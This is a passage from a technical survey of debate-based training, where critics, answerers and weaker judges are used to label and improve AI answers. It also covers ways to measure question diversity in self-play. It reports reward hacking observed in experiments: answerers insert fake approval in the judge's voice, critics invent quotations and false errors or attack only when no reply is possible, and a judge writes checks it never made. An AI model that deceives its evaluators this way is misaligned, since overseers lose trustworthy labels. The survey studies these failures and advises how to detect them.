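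Rebuttals had little effect on the judge's verdicts. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with the full debate as with the critic's opening message alone in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. The opening message had already pointed out where to look, and the judge seldom changed its verdict after checking there. With the smaller Qwen pair, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the verdicts were no more accurate overall. A full debate with the larger Qwen pair used about 60,000 tokens per problem, against 31,000 for an answer, one critique and a verdict. For labelling answers from models that aren't being trained in the game, the shorter version is the better choice.

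### Choosing among many answers and critiques

Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate the labels were, but not whether optimizing for those labels leads a model to give better answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a way to test this without the expense of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers and then 50 critiques of each answer. The critic had to attack every answer and could not concede. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, replied "yes" or "no" to whether the answer was right. The score was the judge's probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

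The researchers then imitated training by choosing the best of *n* samples. For the answerer, this means drawing *n* answers at random from the 50, with replacement, and keeping the one with the highest score. If *i* is an answer's rank from the bottom in a pool of *N*, its chance of selection is

(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The top answer out of 50 has a 2 per cent chance of being chosen when *n* is 1 and an 18 per cent chance when *n* is 10, so a larger *n* stands in for more training. The critic keeps the critique that gives the answer its lowest score, and the answerer picks the answer that scores highest against that critic, as in the max-min formula. The study measures how often the chosen answer is right, not how often the judge is right.

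The main experiments used 28 questions that Sonnet answered correctly more than 5 but at most 60 per cent of the time. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of grid puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in Lean). Without a critic, choosing answers by the judge's score raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, it favoured answers that exploited the judge's errors, so the chosen answers scored higher but were right less often. Adding a critic reversed this, lowering the judge's scores and increasing the number of right answers. It also reduced the exploitation of the judge's errors on the Lean proofs.

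Making the critic stronger had no clear effect on the answerer's accuracy. When the critic chose the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one, the change in accuracy was within the margin of error in all three domains. That seems to count against the max-min argument, which depends on the strongest critique. But the estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on a few samples, so a small gain could have gone undetected. Adding a critic had also brought accuracy close to its ceiling on some questions, which left little room for improvement.

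The "ordinary" critic was also stronger than it sounds, because each answer's score was averaged over all of that answer's critiques. A follow-up posted with the study found that averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique had little effect except on programming problems with rebuttals. A developer who can generate several critiques per answer should therefore try averaging the judge's scores before training a critic to win.

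Selecting critiques by how much they lower the judge's score can reward false reasoning, as one published example shows. A program used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk on a tree. An ordinary critique tried the smallest two-branch case, calculated an average of 6 steps, which matched the formula, and left the judge's score at 0.59. The strongest critique calculated 4 for the same case, declared the formula wrong, and lowered the score to 0. The correct value is 5, because the first step reaches one leaf and the walk from there to the other leaf takes four more steps on average. The strongest critique's verdict is therefore a correct label for the program, but using the critique itself as a training example would teach a false calculation.

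Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. This differs from what Elasky and colleagues found, perhaps because Arcadia's critic had to attack right answers too. A critic that was allowed to agree would often have left those answers alone, so they wouldn't have needed a defence. Extra thinking by the answerer didn't explain the gains on the programming problems and puzzles. On the Lean proofs, giving the answerer as many extra tokens as the debate used worked better than the debate.

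The general pattern also held on a second set of 30 questions, chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes but not always solved. But the study was small. The debaters also couldn't reason in private before speaking, so critics often raised several false alarms before finding a real flaw. Training might teach an answerer a trick that fools the judge on many questions, and choosing among samples can't reproduce this because the model doesn't carry what it learns from one question to the next. The method is cheaper than training, but with 20 rebuttals to each critique it still needed over 52,000 calls to the debater and cost about 500 dollars per question. Without rebuttals it needs only 2,550 calls.

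### An audit before training

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) recommends a check that takes much less work. The developer collects a small sample of answers to the kind of task planned for training and establishes which are right. The judge and the critic each assess every answer separately, and the judge assesses it again after reading the critique. If the critic's macro-F1 is no higher than the unaided judge's, debate is unlikely to help, even with more rounds.

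The sample should be large enough to detect the smallest gain that would make the critiques worthwhile. In the tests above, 120 puzzles gave a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, while 976 coding problems gave one of about 4. A hundred or so answers can therefore confirm a 15-point gain but not a 5-point one. The test should also compare critiques with the obvious alternatives of giving the judge a better prompt or using the stronger model as the judge. For the larger Qwen pair, the simpler prompt alone produced a gain about half the size of the original one.

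The answer key needs checking as well, because an error in it can make a sound debate look like a failure. In BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues' automated review flagged problems in 646 of 1,140 tasks. One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and the last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test's expected answer was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Mathematics problems whose key gives only the final answer have a different weakness. Models sometimes reach the right number through steps that make no sense, and a critic who says so would be scored as mistaken.

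The developer also needs to find out whether the judge checks objections or just accepts them. Reading transcripts helps, but a judge can write a convincing table of checks that it never made, as the gpt-oss judge did. A more direct test is to attach true objections to 100 wrong answers and persuasive false ones to 100 right answers. A judge that rejects 80 of the wrong answers and only 10 of the right ones is checking the objections. If it rejects 80 of the wrong answers but also 70 of the right ones, it is mostly accepting objections unchecked, and a critic trained to win against it would soon learn to make false ones. The developer should repeat this test during training with the critic's newest objections, since a judge that passes with an untrained critic may still fail with a trained one.

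## Training the answerer and the critic against each other

An audit of untrained players doesn't show how they will behave after training. As they train, the answerer learns what the judge accepts, and the critic learns what makes it reject an answer. Either may find it easier to exploit the judge's errors than to do better work, a form of reward hacking known as *judge exploitation*. The answerer can do this by making wrong answers look right, and the critic by discrediting correct ones. Developers train the two together in the hope that each will expose the other's attempts to mislead the judge.

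### Debaters with assigned sides

The first experiments trained models to argue rather than to answer. Anthropic (2023) described a design in which the debaters learn by self-play and the judge learns from questions with known answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that this work found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy, and then finds one using another method.

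The questions were about short stories that the debaters could read, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one, in two speeches each. Both debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates.

To produce training data, the debater writes two speeches at each of its turns, and the debate continues from both. The reward *r* for a speech is the judge's final confidence in that debater's side, averaged over the continuations. Ordinary DPO would record only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

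1 / (1 + exp(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

If the speeches score 0.7 and 0.5, the target is 80 per cent. If they score 0.52 and 0.50, the target is about 53 per cent, so a near tie has little effect on the model.

Training debaters against each other raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant, who faces no opponent, produced no such improvement. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story, while the consultant's second speech mostly repeated quotations from its first. The debaters' skill also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge they hadn't trained with. Their win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who had apparently learned what persuaded one particular judge.

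Rebuttals did little to improve the judge's accuracy. Averaged over the training checkpoints, the judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate and 75 per cent of the time after reading speeches for both sides by writers who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Because the system assigned the answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better ones.

### One model in both roles

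Kenton and colleagues let the answerer choose its own answer. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model from Google DeepMind plays both the answerer and the critic. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not trained. On its own, the judge solves about 67 per cent of the test problems. The larger model starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it, so for most of training a weaker model judges a stronger one.

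The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Half are for training and half for testing. All of them have known answers, but the debate game doesn't use these for training, and they serve only to measure its effect.

Each training example focuses on one turn. For the answerer's turn, the model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution receives one critique, and the judge votes eight times on each exchange. For the critic's turn, the system keeps one solution fixed and the model writes several critiques of it. Suppose the solution to the coat problem is 80 euros. In one critique, the critic writes that the cut applies to 100 euros, and the judge then accepts the solution in one vote out of eight. In another, the critic complains about the layout, and the judge accepts the solution in six. The critiques receive rewards of 0.875 and 0.25,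 the fractions of votes that didn't accept the solution. Both critiques addressed the same solution, so the difference can't come from an easier opponent.

Both players reason before they write, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. The critic has a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and loses reward in proportion to any excess.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two single-player methods: RLAIF with the same judge, which serves as the baseline, and RLVR.

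| Training | What determines the answerer's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | The judge, from the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | The judge, from the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| RLVR | The known answer | 77.3% |

The gap between RLAIF and RLVR is what the judge's errors cost the answerer. Debate recovered this share of it:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45.

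The 45 per cent figure is uncertain because it rests on three RLAIF runs, four debate runs and a single RLVR run. The share would be 57 per cent if the true RLVR peak were one point lower, and 37 per cent if it were one point higher. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

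The more useful difference was that the baseline's accuracy fell after its peak, even though its reward kept rising, while the debate model's accuracy stayed near its highest level. A developer without known answers to measure accuracy against can't find the peak, so they must stop training at an arbitrary point, which would probably be well past the baseline's best version.

### Measuring how well the judge still judges

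Kenton and colleagues track exploitation with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Its formula is

MCC = (RA × WR − WA × RR) / √[(RA + WA)(RA + RR)(WR + WA)(WR + RR)],

where RA and RR are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and WA and WR are the same for wrong answers.

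Here are three invented cases, each with 100 answers of which 70 are right. For simplicity, the judge votes once on each.

| Case | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answerer's mean reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.52 |
| The answerer exploits the judge | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.93 | 73% | 0.25 |
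| The critic exploits the judge | 20 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.22 | 48% | 0.24 |

In the first case, the MCC is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / √(70 × 70 × 30 × 30) = 1,100 / 2,100 = 0.52. In the second, it is (68 × 5 − 25 × 2) / √(93 × 70 × 30 × 7), or about 290 / 1,169 = 0.25. The answerer's reward has risen from 0.70 to 0.93 even though it gives no more right answers than before. The MCC falls by about half, but the judge's accuracy drops by only 7 points because most answers are right and the judge now accepts nearly all of them.

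The third case has almost the same MCC as the second, although the judge makes the opposite mistake. The coefficient can also fall when the judge hasn't changed. If 90 of the 100 answers were right and the judge accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the first case, the MCC would be 0.40 instead of 0.52. Accuracy changed by less than ten points in most of these runs, so this effect should be small there. Recording the two acceptance rates alongside the coefficient is still worthwhile.

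In the RLAIF runs, the MCC fell steadily. In the debate runs, it held for much longer.

### What the answerer learned without a critic

The baseline answerer learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or the absent critic, declaring its solution sound. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. It also wrote with more authority, relied on shortcuts, and sometimes called the problem itself flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

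In one published example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, in order, during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, letter 8 has already been typed, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The answerer assumed that letter 9 had yet to arrive and would be typed first. Any subset of the first seven letters could still be on the pile, which gave 2⁷, or 128, orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The answerer added imagined approval to its wrong argument, including "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

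Rewards on fresh problems don't reveal that a model has learned to fool the judge. A large gap between training and test rewards is usually a sign that a model has memorised more than it has learned. Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller gap with the judge than with RLVR, especially when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. If so, a model could learn a trick on a few exploitable questions and use it on all the others.

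The debate answerer didn't develop these imitations, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Part of the improvement could come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep the two-player game stable, and only about half of each batch trained the answerer. Smaller updates could delay exploitation even if the critiques had no effect. A baseline with the same learning rate would show by how much. Slower training doesn't explain the higher peak as easily.

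### When the critic takes over

Adding a critic means that a second model is trained to persuade the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost all problems, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Such a critic makes the labels unreliable, and if it wins every vote, the answerer has nothing to learn from.

The word limit kept the game balanced. Peak accuracy was similar at 50, 100 and 150 words, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type, and sometimes dominated the game. The limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless the developer restricts the players.

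The usual prompt told the critic to put the truth first and to confirm a correct solution, but this wasn't enough to keep it honest. Early in training, it often confirmed correct solutions. Agreeing usually lowered its reward, so by the end it had nearly stopped doing so and behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

The critic made two main kinds of objection. Some correctly identified steps that the answerer had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, and these persuaded the judge. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a number had to be real, which won a vote or two but rarely a majority. In a published exchange of the first kind, the answerer minimised an expression by using a boundary value that no positive numbers can produce. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected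 the answer. In another exchange, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself in handling a special case. The judge checked that case and accepted the solution.

### Weaker judges and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge to see how much depends on it. They stopped it from reasoning before it replied and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself.

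The critic responded by inventing quotations from the solution, falsely claiming that the answerer had misread the question, and emphasising its claims in capitals. Most of its valid objections concerned simple copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, and its MCC held up much worse than the stronger judge's had, though better than with no critic.

Letting the answerer reply to the critique helped when the judge was weakened. Debate with this rebuttal kept the highest MCC, followed by debate without it and then the baseline, and the test accuracies followed the same order. The answerer trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Both versions of debate are two-player games, so slower training is a less likely explanation for the difference between them. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal did not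 help with the standard judge, presumably because its verdicts already stayed accurate without one.

In its rebuttals, the answerer copied the critic's bold type and capitals and added accusations of its own. The extra turn improved the verdicts and the first answers, but it also produced worse examples of how to argue.

### Instructions to mislead

In another experiment, the answerer was prompted to plant a subtle mistake and give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, and in one case it wrote that its solution was supposed to be wrong. It then learned during training to ignore the instruction, apparently because a correct solution was an easier way to win than a disguised error. Its peak accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary prompt, both with and without a critic.

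The same process gradually weakened the effect of the critic's instruction to be honest. In both cases the reward had more influence than the prompt, and the result was good or bad depending on which behavior was rewarded.

In runs with the weakened judge, the critic was also prompted to mislead by attacking right answers and defending wrong ones. It still invented errors after training, and the judge believed many of them, but the answerer reached roughly the usual accuracy. Kenton and colleagues describe prompted misbehaviour as a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive through training might be harder to correct.

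### Convincing the judge of the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main experiment. To find out whether the model had reached its limit, Kenton and colleagues froze an answerer and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. One version was rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and learned to do so reasonably well. The other had to get the frozen judge to reach the right verdict, by defending right answers as well as attacking wrong ones, and improved only slowly.

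The model could therefore recognise more errors than it could persuade the judge to accept. The judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or the judge may rarely change its first impression. Either would limit how much any critic could contribute, largely regardless of its mathematical ability. The task is also difficult because the judge has to rule on the final answer, so after finding a flaw in the working it may still need to solve the whole problem to know whether the answer is right anyway.

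Two simpler attempts to make the judge harder to fool also failed. Asking it to choose the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation than in the baseline, because its preferences depended on more than correctness. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterward.

### Better answers from a failing judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which the answers improved while the critic learned to exploit the judge. A single 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played both answerer and critic on the harder problems in the MATH set, and Llama 3.1 8B judged. In the shorter version of the game, the critic spoke once, after the answer. In the longer version, the answerer replied to the critique, and then the critic spoke again to end the game.

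Both versions raised the answerer's accuracy more than training on the judge alone did, though less than RLVR. About 50 steps into the longer game, the judge's own accuracy began to fall sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often calling it incomplete. It had also learned to agree with the solution in its first message and attack it in its last, when the answerer could no longer respond.

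Answers can still improve under such a judge as long as right ones receive higher rewards than wrong ones. Suppose a group contains two right answers and two wrong ones. A perfect judge gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, each 0.5 away from the mean. If false objections reduce the rewards to 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, each is 0.1 away from the mean. The Qwen experiment only subtracted the mean, so in this example training would still push towards right answers, but with a fifth of the strength. GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which would restore the full push but magnify random differences between votes.

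Rising accuracy in the answerer doesn't make the game's other records, such as the judge's verdicts, safe to keep. In the example, the judge votes for right answers only 30 per cent of the time, so a developer who stored its majority verdicts as labels would mark many right answers as wrong, even while the answerer was improving.

The comparison between the two experiments is rough. The Qwen results come from one random seed, and the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the single-player baseline. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited each turn to 768 tokens. The tight limit may have made complaints about incomplete solutions more believable. When the Qwen model itself served as judge, it classified nearly every answer correctly at the start, and the different training methods gave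 similar results. A critic can add little when the judge rarely errs, and Elasky and colleagues dropped several datasets for this reason, including the programming set HumanEval+.

Several repairs address the critic's advantage, but each has a weakness.

| Repair | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Limit the length of critiques | Subtle errors are harder to explain |
| Have both players write their final statements at the same time | Neither can answer a false claim in the other's last message |
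| Give the answerer the last word | The answerer may learn to bluff instead |
| Fine the critic when the answerer exposes a false objection | Somebody has to decide whether the objection is false |
| Let both players win when they agree | Preliminary runs at Google DeepMind that allowed draws did no better than RLAIF |

Only the first and third have had a real test in these experiments. The fine seems most promising where a program can check the objection, for example by running the code on the input that the critic says makes it fail. If the same judge has to impose the fine, a critic that can fool it once can probably do so again.

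### Does the critic need to learn?

A fixed critic would need less compute and couldn't learn new bluffs, but the evidence conflicts on whether training the critic helps. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with fixed critics performed about as well as RLAIF or worse, and conclude that the critic has to train alongside the answerer. Arcadia Alignment, which simulated training by choosing the best of many samples, found that the judge did better with a fixed critic than alone, and that selecting stronger critiques added no clear benefit.

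The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this.

| | Frozen critics at Google DeepMind | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| How the answerer improves | Repeated updates to its weights | Choice among samples for one question at a time |
| The fixed critic | A separate model that nobody trains | The answerer's own model, told to attack every answer |
| Critiques behind each score | One per solution in the main debate runs | An average over 50 |
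| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Programming, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean |
| Evidence | Preliminary runs, reported briefly | 28 main questions, with wide margins of error |

The first difference seems the most important to me. Training, unlike selection among samples, can teach the answerer to exploit a fixed critic's blind spot on every later problem. A fixed critic could then help at first but stop helping during a long run. This would reconcile the two findings, but nobody has shown that it happened.

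Averaging may matter too. One critique can miss a flaw or raise a false alarm, and averaging over 50 critiques smooths out most of this random variation. The frozen critics may also have conceded too often, because an honesty prompt keeps its effect on a critic that never trains, whereas training for reward wears that effect away. And in the main debate runs, the two roles share weights, so practice at finding errors, which a frozen critic doesn't provide, could improve the solutions directly, even if the critiques got no better.

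The way the judge answered is a less likely cause. Arcadia's judge usually answered in a single word, while Google DeepMind's reasoned first and voted eight times. When Arcadia let its judge reason and sampled it eight times on the programming problems, the results for the critic hardly changed.

A direct test would train three answerers on the same problems, with the same number of critiques per solution. The first would face a frozen copy of the starting model, the second a critic that trains its own separate weights, and the third a critic that shares the answerer's weights. Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of training the critic, and comparing the last two would show whether practising criticism improves the answers.

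### What to record during a run

A developer can't detect exploitation from the answerer's reward, because successful exploitation raises it. The developer needs a separate set of questions with known answers, drawn from the same kinds of task as the training questions but never used in training. If the answerer gets 150 of 500 such questions wrong and the judge accepts a third of those wrong answers, the standard error of the acceptance rate is about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rise like the one in the invented cases above, from 33 to 83 per cent, long before it is complete.

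| Record at regular intervals | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Answerer's accuracy on the known questions | It falls while the reward rises |
| Share of wrong answers that the judge accepts | It rises, so the answerer may be exploiting the judge |
| Share of right answers that the judge rejects | It rises, so the critic may be exploiting the judge |
| Length of critiques and the critic's win rate | Both climb together |
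| Length of the judge's reasoning | It shrinks, as it did in the RLAIF baseline |
| How often the critic agrees with right answers | It approaches zero |
| Text that imitates the judge or the opponent | It appears at all |

A steady win rate isn't evidence of progress, so Kenton and colleagues also played each version of the answerer against earlier and later versions of the critic. The answerer kept improving against a given critic for roughly the first 40 per cent of training, and the critic kept improving against a given answerer for roughly the first 25 per cent. After that neither improved consistently, which suggests when a developer could have stopped training to save computation.

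Debate costs more than single-player training. It adds a critique to every solution, needs more steps to reach its peak, and complicates the software. Using separate weights for the two roles would also double the memory. In the small-scale Qwen experiment, each step ran eight debates on each of 64 questions, 512 in all, and cost about $2.50 on a hosted training service, so 100 steps cost about $250. Testing four settings three times each would cost about $3,000, and a larger model could cost ten times as much.

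### Which critiques are safe to reuse

A developer may want to keep some of the critiques to train a future critic. Choosing them by both the verdict and the known or checked answer is better than choosing them by whether the critic won.

| Final answer | Judge's verdict | Using the critique as a good example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Rejected | Unsafe, unless a check confirms a real gap in the working |
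| Right | Accepted | Safe if the critic agreed for sound reasons; otherwise treat the objection as suspect |
| Wrong | Rejected | Safe only if the fault it names exists and affects the answer |
| Wrong | Accepted | Possibly a sound critique that the judge failed to appreciate, so worth checking |

Critiques from late in training need the most careful checking, as do all critiques written for a weak judge. A program can do some of this checking. It can search the solution for every passage the critique quotes, and discard the critique if one is missing. If the solution is code, it can also run the code on any input that supposedly makes it fail. A person, or a model that neither player has trained against, must check the remaining objections.

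False objections can still be useful if the developer labels them as false. Some could help train a new judge, as long as the developer keeps others back to test it.

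## Measuring and preserving diversity

Repetition in a game's records is hard to spot, because two questions can differ in wording and topic and still have the same solution.

### What a diversity measure counts

Each kind of variety needs its own measure.

| Variety of | Common measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Overlap of short word sequences (n-grams), as in the BLEU score | Paraphrases of one question count as different |
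| Topic | Distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent texts | A coat and a house can need the same percentage calculation |
| Required skill | Skill labels, or a comparison of programs that solve the questions | A broken question also gets a label |
| Reasoning path | Several solutions to each question, grouped by method | Two accounts of one method can look like two methods |
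| Opponent strategy | A record of which strategies the players use and which ones beat which | Rare strategies may not appear in the sample |

Suppose a questioner writes 100 differently worded questions, of which 90 need percentages and 10 need geometry. If *p* is the share of questions that need a given skill, the effective number of skills is the exponential of the entropy:

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*) = exp(−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1) = exp(0.325) ≈ 1.4.

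An even spread over ten skills would give 10. Simply counting the skills would give 2 for the first set and hide how rare geometry is.

The Vendi score applies the same idea without labels. To compute it, one divides a table of similarities between every pair of items by the number of items, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues. If questions have a similarity of 1 when they need the same skill and 0 otherwise, the 100 questions again score 1.4. If the measure treats every new wording as completely different, they score 100. If an encoder gives every pair a similarity of 0.5, they score about 19, and 1,000 such questions score about 63. Vendi scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size scored with the same similarity measure.

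Reasoning paths can become less diverse even when the questions remain varied. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on board games made models concentrate on fewer moves than their gain in accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves for each position partly prevented this. The equivalent for a mathematics game would be to keep several correct methods for each question.

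### Different questions that need the same skill

R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by their BLEU scores and lowers each question's reward by the share of the batch in its group. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a questioner to get around this penalty and calls the problem the "diversity illusion". The questioner can reuse questions from earlier rounds, because the penalty covers only the current batch, as does G-Zero's penalty on near-copies. It can also reword a question. Three of the published questions ask, in slightly different words, how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" have no two vowels next to each other.

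A later study, *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), measured the second problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol sorted 200 of R-Zero's fifth-round training questions by kind of task, and three kinds made up 59.5 per cent. R-Zero's method split the largest kind into 22 groups. Suppose 44 of 100 questions in a batch are of one kind. Each would lose 0.44 of its reward if they formed a single group, but only 0.02 if they were split into 22 equal groups.

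R-Diverse compares questions by their solutions instead of their wording. A coding model writes a short Python program to solve each question, using neutral names such as *x* and *n1*, and an encoder turns the program into an embedding. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits with a given number of heads and legs then has an embedding similar to that of one about cars and motorcycles with a given number of wheels.

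The system also stores the embeddings of questions from earlier rounds that passed the agreement filter. A new question's memory penalty is

½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25),

where both similarities are to the stored questions. A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is half of the largest difficulty reward in this version of the game. The first term discourages copies of a single old question, and the second discourages questions from a crowded area. To prevent forgetting, the answerer also takes 30 per cent of its training questions from earlier rounds.

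These are R-Diverse's averages on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 48.98 | 50.07 | 50.68 | 51.63 | 52.59 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.18 | 54.18 | 54.70 | 55.40 | 55.95 | 56.46 |

On the smaller model, R-Zero peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to its starting point. Most of R-Diverse's gain came in the first round, when the memory was still empty, so the memory must help mainly in the later rounds, when R-Zero declined.

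The 4B runs with parts of the system removed support this. The final score was 49.62 with both the memory penalty and the old questions removed, 49.88 with only the penalty removed, 51.18 with only the old questions removed, and 50.50 with the skill measure removed. Li, He and colleagues give no margins of error, so the order of the smaller effects is uncertain.

GPT-4o compared each new question with the three nearest earlier questions. The share it labelled duplicates rose from 71 to 84 per cent in R-Zero and fell from 59 to 53 per cent in R-Diverse. Under its instructions, questions that used the same technique counted as duplicates, and so did doubtful cases. The trends are therefore more informative than the levels, but by this standard more than half of R-Diverse's questions were still duplicates.

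R-Diverse's advantage over R-Zero was only 0.7 points, instead of 3.5, when Li, Huang and colleagues ran both systems on the 4B model. R-Diverse's best average was 49.82, against 49.10 for R-Zero. The evaluations differed, since the untrained model scored 46.17 in their tests and 42.58 in the original ones. Each team was promoting its own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

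### Blocking part of the vocabulary

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) reports that the questioner in an R-Zero-style game stopped developing almost at once. Between the first and second rounds, average agreement among the answerer's replies rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with a 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with an 8B model. Both second-round averages are above the filter's upper limit of 0.7, so most new questions were too easy. The Vendi score levelled off at the same time.

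Self-BLEU, the average overlap in wording between each question and the others, stayed flat. So did the novelty rate, the share of questions whose embedding is more than a set distance from every earlier one. Both are common measures of diversity, but a question with a new story can score well on them without requiring any new reasoning. For example, one fifth-round question asks how many batches make 60 cookies if each batch fills five trays of 12. Replacing the cookies and trays with apples and crates would change the wording but not the division.

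Vocabulary dropout forces the questioner to vary its output. Before each batch, a program blocks a random 15 or 25 per cent of the tokens the questioner can use, except those needed for the required format, by setting their probability to zero. Because the selection changes with each batch, the questioner can't rely on a fixed phrase or a fixed substitute for it. The blocking applies both while the questioner trains and while it writes questions for the answerer, and it adds no appreciable computation. Raising the sampling temperature, a simpler way to make unlikely tokens more common, failed because at 1.5 or more the questioner couldn't fill a batch with valid questions and answers.

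Dineen and colleagues ran each setting three times and averaged the answerer's scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Full vocabulary | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15 per cent blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25 per cent blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The larger model gained 4.4 points from the stronger setting, but the smaller one lost 1.8, so a developer would need to tune the share of blocked tokens for each model. Much of the 4.4-point gain came from small competition tests with noisy scores. On AMC problems, the 8B model's score rose from 40.8 (standard error 7.7) to 51.7 (standard error 3.6). Two existing methods that slow the narrowing of the questioner's token choices averaged 41.6 and 41.5 on the 8B model.

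The questions became more varied but less reliable. In this version of the game, the answerer trains on the questioner's stated answer. GPT-4.1-mini checked the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter.

| Questions | 4B, full vocabulary | 4B, 25% blocked | 8B, full vocabulary | 8B, 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the filter | 946 | 1,222 | 510 | 1,408 |
| Well posed | 850 | 925 | 465 | 1,112 |
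| Correct stated answer | 275 | 269 | 163 | 325 |

With the 8B model, blocking doubled the number of questions with correct answers, although their share fell from 32 to 23 per cent. With the 4B model, blocking added 276 questions to the training set without adding any correct answers. That may be why the 4B model lost accuracy, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

The added variety was also present among correctly answered questions. The 4B model's sets of these from the blocked and full vocabularies were almost equal in size, and the blocked-vocabulary set had a Vendi score 7.1 higher. Dineen and colleagues also took the 8B model's questions, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on them. It averaged 41.3 on seven benchmarks when trained on questions from the blocked vocabulary and 38.2 when trained on questions from the full one.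 This is the better evidence that variety itself helped, because the filtering removed most of the wrong answers from both sets.

### When novelty rewards a broken question

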